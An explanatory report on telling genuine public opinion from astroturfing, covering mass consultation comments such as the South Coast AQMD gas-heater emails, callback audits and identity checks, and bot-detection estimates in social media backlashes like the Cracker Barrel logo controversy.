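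Rewards can also skew consultation responses. In Ireland, shops reportedly offered vouchers to customers who responded to a vaping consultation. Vouchers bring in people who would otherwise have stayed silent, all recruited from one side of the argument. Their opinions may still be sincere, and some customers would have responded anyway. But if the reward depends on giving a particular answer, the agency has little reason to trust that answer.

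Campaign messages made up 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to the UK's 2012 consultation on plain cigarette packaging. Maani and Gilmore cite the case as an example of the tobacco industry's methods, but both sides ran campaigns. The government's 2013 summary counted 427,888 campaign responses (64%) against plain packs and 238,101 in favour. Among the 2,444 people and organisations that wrote detailed responses, about 53% supported plain packs and 43% wanted no action, but neither set of responses measures public opinion.

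### Substance over volume

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed these problems in a 2021 recommendation that drew on the report by Balla and colleagues. It treats mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments separately. For mass comments, it favours software that finds duplicates, and it lets agencies post one example instead of thousands of identical letters. It advises agencies to flag computer-generated comments or store them separately. Under the recommendation, people who find their names on comments they didn't send should be able to have the comment removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline. When an agency publishes its final rule, it should also disclose whether it relied on comments it knew to be computer-generated or falsely attributed.

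The advice on duplicates and stolen names is still sound, but the category of computer-generated comments is less useful now that it includes comments from citizens who asked a chatbot for help.

US law makes it easier for agencies to disregard the number of responses. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to let people submit data, views or arguments and to consider the relevant ones, but not to follow the majority. Courts check whether the agency answered the significant points. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's net neutrality repeal but sent three issues back to the agency. One was the effect on public safety. A California county and its fire service had raised this issue, and the FCC's failure to deal with it properly would have mattered just as much if nobody else had raised it.

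In April 2025, President Donald Trump directed agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful without first inviting comments, where a legal exception for "good cause" applied. When agencies repeal rules this way, they have no comments to assess beforehand, so the principle that substance matters more than volume has no effect.

Officials may be swayed by numbers whatever the law requires. The broadband industry evidently thought so, given the $4.2 million it spent. The UK vaping consultation offers a partial test, because the government published a percentage for nearly every question. It described respondents as "strongly in favour" of a ban on disposable vapes, and went ahead with one. On flavours, 51% of respondents opposed restrictions and 47% supported them. The government still took powers to restrict flavours, and wrote that the feedback "shows support" for doing so.

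In that case, officials did not base the policy on the totals, but cited them when they were useful and played them down otherwise. One consultation can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the objection is partly right. A faker doesn't need to change the mind of an official who already agrees and only lacks a number to quote. So an agency that decides on substance should still screen its totals before publishing them. Its summary should open with the arguments it received and its answers to them, and leave the percentages for an annex.

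## Asking the named authors and checking identity

Screening can show that responses look alike or arrived together, but not whether the people named on them agreed to send them. The direct way to find out is to ask those people. A regulator in Southern California tried this after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing one of its proposals, and it got five replies.

### The South Coast emails

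The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to shift homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. Households could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

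Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, but more than 20,000 opposed these rules. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer when the newspaper asked who had paid for the campaign.

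CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, although it sells AI tools that personalise messages. The company also denies sending any email without consent, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. Clevinger earlier told a trade magazine that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. A response from about 4% of them would have produced 20,000 emails. If his account is right, this was an organised campaign by real people.

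The denial about consent matters more than the denial about AI, because an AI-drafted email is still authentic if the named sender approved it.

District staff found one email that thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his staff had drafted. They also found several messages that came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Neither finding settles whether the named senders consented. A sloppy campaign with willing senders could have thanked Nastri by mistake, and a platform that sends mail for its users might well use one address for many of them.

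The district's cybersecurity team therefore contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed sending a message and three said they knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people, who all denied sending anything.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

The Los Angeles Times article also appeared in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Whether AI generated the comments and whether they swayed the decision are both open questions, but the headline presents them as settled. The article described the use of AI as unclear and attributed the view that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board to people inside the agency, who pointed to the unusual volume. Their view deserves some weight, but a large volume shows only that the emails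 got the district's attention.

Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have a reason to boast about their campaigns. When the newspaper later questioned him, he said the emails were part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules.

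The board was also under legal pressure. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor appointed by President Trump, warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes and the strain on the power grid.

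The rules would have passed if two members had switched sides, so even a small influence could have decided the vote. But there is no evidence that the emails persuaded any particular member, and the district's spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board. The board might have voted the same way without the emails.

### Official findings and a new law

In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district said its review of language patterns and metadata had made the emails suspect, but it has not definitively concluded that AI generated them. It is considering requiring human verification for every submission. Advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud, but Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. Twenty-two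 state and local officials have made a similar request, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*.

State legislators acted sooner, passing a bill prompted partly by the South Coast case. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it 74 to 0 and the Senate approved the final version 37 to 0. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't submit far more than an ordinary person would. The law will probably take effect in January 2027.

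The ban covers forgery only when the forger uses AI. If Clevinger is telling the truth about AI, the new offence would not have applied to the South Coast emails even if every name on them was stolen, though older fraud laws might have. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) describes those tools as checking audio, images and video, so they may be little help with email text.

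Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show whether the named person had agreed to the message.

A coalition of local-government associations also overstated the audit's result, telling legislators that "many" people had denied sending messages when the district had found three.

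### What five replies can show

Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, since one stolen identity may be an offence. They are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false.

Suppose first that the five people who replied were a random sample of all the senders. Three denials out of five is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of false emails runs from about 15% to 95%, so the audit can't rule out any share in that range. If 15% of the emails were false, three or more denials in five replies would occur about one time in 40, and if 95% were false, three or fewer would be about as rare.

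But the five people who replied were probably not a random sample. There is no sign that the district chose the 172 at random, and those it contacted decided for themselves whether to reply. Someone whose name was stolen may be angry enough to answer, which would raise the share of denials. Someone who never used the email address on the comment won't see the question, which would lower it. It is safer to give a range that allows for any answer from the other 167 people. The false share among the 172 could be anywhere from 3 ÷ 172, or 2%, if all 167 sent their emails, to 170 ÷ 172, or 99%, if none did.

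Contacting more people would not fix this. To estimate a share to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs about 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 385 replies. Only 2.9% of the people the district contacted replied, so it would have had to contact about 13,000, roughly two-thirds of all the senders. The sampling error would shrink, but 97% of those people would still not reply. A small sample with a high response rate would give a much better estimate.

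| Audit | People contacted | Replies | Denials | Possible false share among those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast | 172 | 5 | 3 | 2% to 99% |
| Hypothetical: bigger mailing, same response rate | 13,244 | 385 | 231 | 2% to 99% |
| Hypothetical: small sample, persistent follow-up | 200 | 160 | 96 | 48% to 68% |

Sampling error widens the last range to roughly 41% to 75% for the whole set of emails. This range is imprecise, but it would rule out a campaign that was entirely genuine or entirely forged. If tracing and questioning each person took an hour, one employee could finish in five weeks.

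### Designing a better callback audit

The auditor should use a random number generator to choose the sample from the complete list of comments. Otherwise staff will tend to pick the messages that look strangest, and the result will exaggerate the problem.

A case from the San Francisco Bay Area shows why the number of people contacted matters. The Bay Area Air District was considering its own limits on gas water heaters when its board members received emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails and that the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed at least 10 used people's names without their consent. That sets a minimum of about 12%, but the true share can't be estimated without knowing how many people the newspaper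 reached. Ten denials from ten people would suggest a much higher share than ten denials from 60.

Later coverage dropped the uncertainty. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) writes as if no concerned resident had sent any of the 85 emails. Green reports that the oil company Chevron gave about $150,000 to the Bay Area Council, the business group behind the campaign, in the second quarter of 2026. The Chronicle had exposed the emails by March, so the payment isn't evidence that Chevron funded them.

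Their effect on policy is unclear too. Staff recommended a one-year delay in spring 2026, but the board decided in May to move forward. Evergreen Action, which supports the rule, welcomed the decision in *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026).

Once the auditor has a random sample, speed matters because people forget. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that officials in Forsyth County questioned emails supporting a project by the pipeline company Williams. County commissioners had received 1,000 to 1,500 near-identical messages through CiviClick, by one commissioner's count. When two commissioners replied to some of the senders, those people said they hadn't written. "They didn't know who Transco was," the board's chairman told a Williams employee, referring to the pipeline. Williams said in 2025 that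 residents had chosen to take part and might have forgotten. That is possible after several months but much less likely after a few days, especially if the auditor shows people the message.

The same dispute shows why the wording of the question matters. A Williams spokesperson said that residents had to complete the steps and send the messages themselves. But the employee who appeared before the commissioners said that people had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure", and he did not confirm that they had agreed to the particular message. A person who ticked a box about affordable energy might truthfully answer yes if an auditor asked whether they had joined the campaign, and no if asked whether they had ever seen the email, in which case the email would not be authentic.

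A neutral question might read: "We received the message below under your name. Did you send it, did you allow someone else to send it for you, or neither?" The answer options should include "not sure". The auditor should also ask people who allowed someone else to send it whether they had approved this particular message. It should avoid words such as "fraud" and "AI", which can lead people to disown a message they now regret. It can ask separately whether the message expresses their opinion, because someone whose name was used without permission may still agree with it.

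Many people ignore an unexpected email from a government agency or take it for a scam, so the auditor should also telephone, send a letter or visit. Where the law allows, the contact details should come from an independent record, because a forger may control the email address they supplied and could use it to confirm the message.

Some people will still not answer, and following up with a random sample of them shows how much their silence skews the result. Suppose an agency emails 1,000 people and 100 reply, 60 of whom deny sending the message. Staff then choose 100 of the other 900 at random and reach them all, and 20 deny it. The estimate for all 1,000 people is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%, compared with 60% from the first replies alone.

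An audit also needs a comparison group, because some people deny making the comments sent in their names even in ordinary consultations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, announced that it would send a two-question survey to people named on randomly chosen comments from 2013 to 2017. According to MeriTalk, the share who said they had not made the comment ranged from 5% to 30% across ten agencies, and the share who confirmed it ranged from 48% to 87%. Since denials did not exceed 30% at any agency, at least a fifth of people at the agency with 48% must have given neither answer. A 10% denial rate in a suspect campaign may be no worse than usual. The South Coast district could have questioned people who wrote in without CiviClick's help and compared their denial rate with that of people who used it.

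The anonymous website *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets people search the names on the South Coast comments. It may help victims come forward, but its reports can't replace a random sample because victims have more reason to search and report than satisfied senders do.

Even a good audit estimates only what share of the messages are false, not which ones. If 60% of the South Coast emails were false, about 8,000 people would still have objected, and deleting the whole batch would have discarded their objections too.

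### Checking identity when people comment

An agency can avoid some of this work by checking people as they comment. The available checks prove different things, and each excludes some people who have a right to be heard.

| Check | What it shows | How a faker may pass | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Someone with access to the mailbox approved the message | Open many mailboxes | People who don't use email or who miss the link |
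| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | Use AI or pay people to solve it | Some disabled people |
| Address check | The name and address match a record | Copy real details from a marketing list | Homeless people and recent movers |
| Government ID | The details match an official document | Use a stolen or forged document | People without documents or afraid to show them |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | The holder has a credential meant to be limited to one per person | Rent, buy or steal credentials | People who can't reach the issuer or don't trust it |

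Email confirmation would have been the most useful cheap check in the South Coast case. The district could have sent each named person a copy of the message with a link to confirm or disown it. This would have directly checked whether the person had agreed to the message, at least where the address was theirs, whether or not AI wrote it. But people who overlook the link may be genuine commenters, so the agency should keep their messages and report them as unconfirmed.

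A CAPTCHA does not show that the named person consented, since a contractor can solve it and then enter someone else's name. An address check has a similar weakness, as the stolen identities in the net neutrality consultation showed. It does help when a decision concerns one area, because it can separate residents from outsiders. Mailing a postcard with a code to the address is a stronger check than matching the address against a database, because the person has to receive the postcard.

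Government ID ties a comment to a particular person more firmly, especially if the person also has to match the photograph in a live check. But it requires respondents to give up the most privacy, and the agency has to protect stored documents that thieves would want.

*Proof-of-personhood credentials* are meant to let commenters show that they are distinct human beings without revealing who they are. An issuer first checks that the applicant is real and doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by inspecting documents in person or scanning the applicant's eyes. The person's device then stores a secret key. When the person comments, the device uses the key to prove that it holds a valid credential and to produce a code that stays the same throughout that consultation but differs elsewhere. The agency can spot a second comment from the same credential but can't learn the person's name or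 connect the comment to their activity on other sites.

This would make it much harder for one operator to invent 20,000 people. It wouldn't show that a commenter wrote or even read the message, and it would show that they live in the district only if the credential also proves residence. A campaign could pay people to lend their credentials. If the issuer wrongly refused someone a credential, that person would lose access to every consultation that required one.

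Requiring any of these checks would change long-standing practice in the United States. Federal law doesn't oblige commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify them, and every agency in an earlier GAO study accepted anonymous comments. In California, people may comment at local public meetings under an alias. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed the new state law, argued that officials could not accurately separate human comments from AI ones without invading commenters' privacy. Losing that privacy is a real danger for a gas fitter who supports a rule his employer opposes, or a tenant who complains about a landlord, because comments often become public records. The Bay Area emails came to light through a records request.

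Identity checks also discourage genuine commenters. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that online comments had opened consultations to carers, shift workers and disabled people, and she recommended light checks such as asking for a postcode. But anyone can type a plausible postcode, so this check stops only careless fakers.

An agency can reduce these drawbacks by separating a person's identity from their opinion. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests validating people first and then granting them anonymity. Elections already work this way, since officials check who may vote without recording how each person voted. Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners* calls a ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, because each voter is registered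 and each vote counts once.

Few consultations justify such an elaborate process. An agency can accept arguments from anyone, including anonymous authors, and needs stronger checks only for personal testimony and for comments it intends to count. For those, it can offer checks by email, by post or in person, keep identity records separate from the published comments, and delete those records once the audit and any legal challenge are over.

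## Judging whether a social media backlash is authentic

A company facing thousands of angry posts usually can't write to the people behind them, as an agency can with the people named on its consultation comments. Many accounts carry no real name, and only the platform has the records that might identify who runs them. Analysts therefore have to work from public behaviour, either scoring each account for signs of automation or looking for groups of accounts that behave too much alike.

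### Scoring single accounts

To score an account, an analyst turns its profile details and recent posts into numbers, such as the account's age, how many times it posts per day, when it posts and how often it repeats the same content. A program trained on accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" combines these numbers into a score. The analyst then picks a cut-off and treats every account that scores above it as a bot.

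Some newer bot detectors also look for signs of AI writing. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs two AI-text detectors on each of an account's posts, then calculates the average score, the spread, the highest and lowest scores, and the share of posts above a threshold. Combining the scores helps because one short post provides very little evidence. But the scores may make a person who edits their posts with a chatbot look like a bot, and they may fail to flag a bot that copies human posts.

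*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that works by asking a language model to classify accounts, using three public collections of labelled accounts. It reports the share of bots caught, the share of flagged accounts that were bots, and the detector's overall accuracy. The false-positive rate can be calculated from these three figures.

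| Collection | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 62% | about 27% |
| Caverlee-2011 | 59% | about 20% |
| Cresci-2017 | 46% | about 10% |

A more cautious detector wrongly flags fewer people but misses more bots. One larger model wrongly flagged about 6% of the people in the TwiBot-20 dataset but caught 23% of the bots. A small model given four worked examples did worse than guessing, flagging about 39% of the people and about 33% of the bots.

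Purpose-built detectors may do better than a prompted language model. But the accounts in these collections date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT, and AI-written accounts are probably harder to detect. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a simulation called BotSim, in which detectors trained on older accounts were less accurate against bots run by language models. A firm that quotes an accuracy figure should say which accounts it tested and when they were active.

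### Finding accounts that act together

A network of fake accounts can escape this kind of scoring if each account looks ordinary by itself. Coordination detection instead compares accounts with one another. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), it relies on the assumption that each genuine user's online behavior is to some degree unique.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) shows the usual steps for finding accounts that may be coordinated. The analyst lists what each account shared, including links, hashtags, images, wording and the accounts it reposted. A program then measures how much each pair of accounts has in common and connects the pairs that overlap more than chance would explain. The analyst treats clusters of connected accounts as suspected coordination.

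Suppose two accounts each posted ten links and eight were the same. A common similarity measure divides the number of shared links by the square root of 10 × 10, which gives 0.8. That score is suspicious if the shared links lead to obscure pages, but not if they lead to the day's biggest news stories, so analysts usually give popular items less weight. They also need to allow for the number of comparisons. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, so a match with a one-in-a-million chance of happening by accident will turn up about 50 times.

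As with form letters, a cluster of coordinated accounts may belong to real people. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. Fans might, for example, agree to post a hashtag at noon.

As *TeleTwin* points out, most coordination detectors look for identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing, all of which AI-run accounts can easily avoid. Comparing the meaning of posts instead of their wording may catch some of these networks of accounts, but people who share an opinion also tend to write similar things.

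Error rates for coordination detection are hard to measure because researchers seldom know for certain which accounts worked together. *TeleTwin* therefore uses a simulation of the messaging service Telegram. *Digital Yard Signs* noted that researchers had also identified and studied relatively few large AI-run campaigns. The Clemson University report covers at least 686 AI-run accounts that posted more than 130,000 times to influence the 2024 US election.

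Outsiders also struggle to get the data. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Jackson says that data from X was cheaper and easier to get when it was still Twitter. His guests, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson, worked around this with tools that count posts without necessarily showing them. They tracked 11 false stories that a Russian campaign had spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. For one about a yacht, they compared the share of posts naming him that also contained "yacht" before and after the story appeared. In the week after their release, the stories made up about 8% of the conversation about him on average.

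A company can use counts like these to see how far a rumour has spread, but not to tell how many of the accounts repeating it are fake. X could check the accounts' login addresses and devices, but an outside analyst can't, and may not even be able to retrieve the posts another analyst classified.

### The Cracker Barrel logo

Cracker Barrel runs nearly 660 country-style restaurants in the United States, with gift shops attached. In August 2025 it replaced its logo, which showed a man in overalls leaning on a barrel, with one that had only the company's name.

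- 18 or 19 August: Cracker Barrel announced the new logo. AP News' *Cracker Barrel expects weaker sales and restaurant traffic after logo controversy* (2025) gives the earlier date, and the social media monitoring firm PeakMetrics gives the later one.
- 20 to 22 August: The company's shares fell 10.5%, a loss of about $100 million in market value, according to Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel's $100M Logo Crisis*. Cyabra sells software for detecting fake accounts.
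- 23 and 24 August: YouGov polled 1,002 US adults about the logo.
- 25 August: The company admitted that it "could have done a better job sharing who we are", Fortune (2025) reported, but it kept the new logo.
- 26 August: President Trump urged the company to bring back the old logo, and its shares rose as much as 6.3%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash* (2025). Later that day the company gave way. The shares rose as much as 7.4% before the market opened the next morning, as Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025) records.
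- 5 September: PeakMetrics' data ended, by which time X users and bots had written more than two million posts about the company.
- 17 September: The company told investors that customer traffic had fallen. It had also stopped remodelling its restaurants.

PeakMetrics flagged 44.5% of a sample of 52,000 posts from the first 24 hours as likely to be automated, compared with 24% for the whole period to 5 September. The full analysis can't have informed the reversal, since it includes the ten days afterwards. PeakMetrics gave its findings to the Wall Street Journal, and Carter (2025) discussed them for public relations staff in *The Scoop* on 29 September, a month after the new logo was dropped.

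Posts on X weren't the only pressure on Cracker Barrel. Besides Trump's message, the company had a call with the White House, which a deputy chief of staff confirmed, according to Fox Business' *Cracker Barrel tight lipped as logo switch incites backlash*.

### Why the bot figures differ

Cyabra reported that 21% of the profiles discussing the logo were fake, less than half of PeakMetrics' first-day figure. Both figures could be right, because Cyabra counted profiles and PeakMetrics counted posts. If 21 of every 100 accounts were fake and posted three times each, while the other 79 posted once, the fakes would write 63 of the 142 posts, or 44%. PeakMetrics did find some accounts that posted the same boycott message 10 to 20 times. The two firms also sampled different accounts, and Cyabra looked beyond X.

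PeakMetrics' two figures cover different periods. Bots can start posting within minutes, while many people hear about a controversy from the news a day or two later. As those people join in, the bot share falls even if every bot keeps posting.

Press coverage made the numbers sound firmer than they were. Carter wrote that about half of the outcry was fake, although PeakMetrics had only flagged posts as "likely" automated and had not confirmed who ran the accounts. Gizmodo went further with the headline "Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say." But in the report Gizmodo quotes, PeakMetrics found that people started the criticism: "Authentic voices articulated cultural dissatisfaction, which bots then amplified." Some of the first large accounts to attack the logo were activist and meme accounts run by people.

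Calls for a boycott were also a small part of the first day, at about 1,000 posts, or 2% of the sample, according to Gizmodo. PeakMetrics flagged 49% of them as bots and found that 70% used identical phrasing. So at least 21% of the boycott posts used the shared wording without being flagged. Either the detector missed some bots or, quite possibly, people were copying a slogan.

PeakMetrics calls the bots "AI-driven", but the signs Carter lists don't require AI. A simple script can produce duplicate messages, constant reposting and activity almost round the clock.

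### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The share of posts a detector flags is not the share that bots wrote. It includes the bots the detector caught and the people it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

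If PeakMetrics' detector catches 80% of bot posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true first-day share of bot posts is (44.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 53%. If it wrongly flags 30% of human posts instead, the share is (44.5 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 29%. PeakMetrics' account of the case gives neither rate, so the table shows results for several, including those from La Gatta and colleagues' tests.

| Assumed error rates | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged | True share, first day | True share, to 5 September |
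|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical: few false positives | 80% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| Hypothetical: many false positives | 80% | 30% | 29% | Impossible (below zero) |
| As on TwiBot-20 | 62% | 27% | 50% | Impossible (below zero) |
| As on Caverlee-2011 | 59% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| As on Cresci-2017 | 46% | 10% | 96% | 39% |

The same 44.5% is consistent with anything from 29% to 96%, depending on error rates the public hasn't seen. (The rates from La Gatta and colleagues count accounts rather than posts. One wrongly flagged person who posts 50 times does more damage to a share of posts than to a share of accounts.)

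The impossible results do rule out some error rates, however. A detector that wrongly flagged 30% of human posts would have flagged about 30% of the two million posts even if no bot had taken part. PeakMetrics flagged 24%, so if its error rates stayed constant, its false-positive rate was at most 24%. If it also caught 80% of bots, their share of first-day posts would have been at least 37%. But the false-positive rate may have been higher at first, because activists who post all day about politics were among the first to arrive, and a detector is more likely to mistake them for bots than someone who posts once about a restaurant.

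A company that buys such an analysis can estimate the error rates by having people check random samples of flagged and unflagged posts. Suppose reviewers conclude that bots wrote 150 of 200 flagged posts and 20 of 200 unflagged ones. If 44.5% of all posts were flagged, the estimated bot share is 0.445 × 75% + 0.555 × 10%, or 39%. The reviewers should see each account's full history, since Weiss's readers did no better than chance when they had only the text.

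### How many bots are normal

The percentage of bots in a backlash means little unless you know the usual percentage, and published estimates of the usual percentage vary widely. Experts who spoke to Rolling Stone put it at 3% to 5% of the accounts commenting on a trending topic. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) covered a company's analysis of the race for governor of Georgia, in which up to one in four replies on X came from accounts the company classed as inauthentic. These figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of accounts and the other a share of replies, and an election may attract more fake accounts than most topics.

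PeakMetrics' later work offers a better comparison for Cracker Barrel. In November 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft, several banks, the US aviation regulator and others, and theories spread that someone had caused them all. PeakMetrics found that suspected bots wrote roughly 30% of the posts promoting these theories (Sabin, 2026, *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*). For the outage at Workday, a business software company, suspected bots wrote 34% of the conspiracy posts and 27% of the other posts.

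PeakMetrics flagged 27% of ordinary posts about a software failure, compared with 24% of posts in the Cracker Barrel conversation as a whole. Its methods may have changed in the year between the two analyses, and one outage is a weak baseline. Still, by its own figures, only the first day of the logo controversy stands out.

The comparison also suggests that bots played a smaller part in the outage story. If the 27% were all mistakes, and the detector caught 80% of real bots, bots would have written only (34 − 27) ÷ (80 − 27), or 13%, of the Workday conspiracy posts. The true figure may well be higher, since some of the accounts in the other posts were probably bots too. PeakMetrics also found suspected bots posting identical messages about the Microsoft outage, which is better evidence of automation than the percentages. Nobody has established who ran the accounts, but a PeakMetrics spokesperson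 said most of the activity was meant to game the platforms' algorithms.

Real people had their own reasons to be suspicious. Speculative posts about the Microsoft outage nearly tripled on its second day, when the fault had lasted more than 12 hours. Senior members of Congress were also asking whether the failures were connected. An affected company would probably have done more good by explaining the fault than by blaming bots.

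The "Snyder Cut" campaign is an older case with a clearer excess of fake accounts. From about 2018, fans demanded that Warner release director Zack Snyder's version of the superhero film *Justice League*. In May 2020, Warner's streaming service, HBO Max, announced that it would, and its executive Robert Greenblatt said that "the fans have asked". Fortune (2022), drawing on Rolling Stone, reports that two analyses commissioned by WarnerMedia classified at least 13% of the accounts in the conversation as fake, compared with the usual 3% to 5%.

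WarnerMedia began investigating only after an edited image of three executives' severed heads spread online in January 2021, according to Business Insider. It had agreed to release the film at least seven months earlier. Knowing about the fake accounts earlier might not have changed its decision, because the analyses found that up to 87% of the accounts appeared genuine. To judge whether there were enough of those fans to justify the cost, WarnerMedia needed to estimate how many people were likely to subscribe, which it could not do by counting fake accounts.

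### Checking a detection firm's figures

The firms that publish these figures also sell protection against bots. In their articles on Cracker Barrel, PeakMetrics warns companies that traditional monitoring tools "are no longer enough", and Cyabra recommends considering "partnerships with authenticity detection services". Their numbers may be accurate, but these firms have little to gain from reporting that a client's critics are mostly real.

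Cyabra's claims about harm deserve particular caution. It calls the fall in Cracker Barrel's shares "concrete evidence" that digital manipulation causes financial damage, but it shows only that fake activity peaked as the price fell. Genuine criticism and news coverage were growing at the same time. Cyabra also credits the fake profiles with 4,452,000 "potential views", which don't measure how many people saw the content. Genuine profiles engaged with the fake content 3,268 times, or less than once per 1,000 potential views.

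Network analysis firms can publish evidence that is easier to check, as Graphika has shown. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian-run accounts supporting Western parties had gone silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the claim to a chart of web-crawler traffic, which doesn't count social media accounts. It also gave Graphika's own numbers for communities around the German party AfD. On the Sunday after the strikes began, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts, compared with 1,037 accounts and 42,040 posts a week earlier. The number of posts fell by 4%, while over the previous 11 weeks the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38% from one week to the next.

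Readers can see from this what Graphika counted and how much it normally varies. They still have to trust its choice of accounts. An institution paying for a bot analysis can ask for more:

- how the firm drew its sample, and whether its percentages refer to posts or accounts;
- the score at which it calls an account a bot, with results at a stricter and a looser cut-off;
- detection and false-positive rates from a recent test that included AI-written accounts;
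- the same measurement for an ordinary week and for a comparable controversy;
- the flagged accounts and posts, so that an independent analyst can check a random sample.

The firm should not publish the list of flagged accounts, because some of them will belong to real people. It can share the list in confidence, as far as the platform's terms and privacy law allow.

### How many real people are angry

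Even a company that knew exactly what share of posts came from bots could not tell from that alone whether a backlash was authentic. If 10,000 customers each post one complaint and someone then adds 8,000 bot posts, the bot share rises from zero to 44%, but the number of angry customers stays the same. Companies that look only at the percentage may dismiss a genuine reaction as fake.

If PeakMetrics' figures are accurate, it did not flag roughly 1.5 million posts about Cracker Barrel. Those posts included jokes, news and people defending the logo as well as complaints, and one person may have written dozens. People who post may also differ from those who don't. Cracker Barrel therefore needed evidence from outside X.

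Some real opposition to Cracker Barrel's new logo existed before the company reversed the change. In YouGov's poll, 76% of respondents preferred the old logo, and 29% said the change made them less likely to eat at Cracker Barrel, while 9% said more likely. Preferring the old logo didn't necessarily mean being angry about the new one, which 38% viewed negatively, 38% viewed neutrally and 23% liked. Only 6% of respondents ate there regularly and 32% never did, so many of those who said they were less likely to go may not have cost the company any sales. The poll also came after several days of national coverage, which bots may have helped to create, but the opinions people formed from that coverage were still their own.

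Customer traffic is the strongest evidence that the backlash reached real customers. AP News reports that traffic was down 1% in early August, before the announcement, and 8% after it. The trade publication CX Dive reports a fall of about 9% from mid-August to the end of the quarter. Traffic had already dropped 16% since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), but a slow decline over years doesn't explain such a sudden change. The remodelled dining rooms don't explain it either, at least directly, because the company had finished only four.

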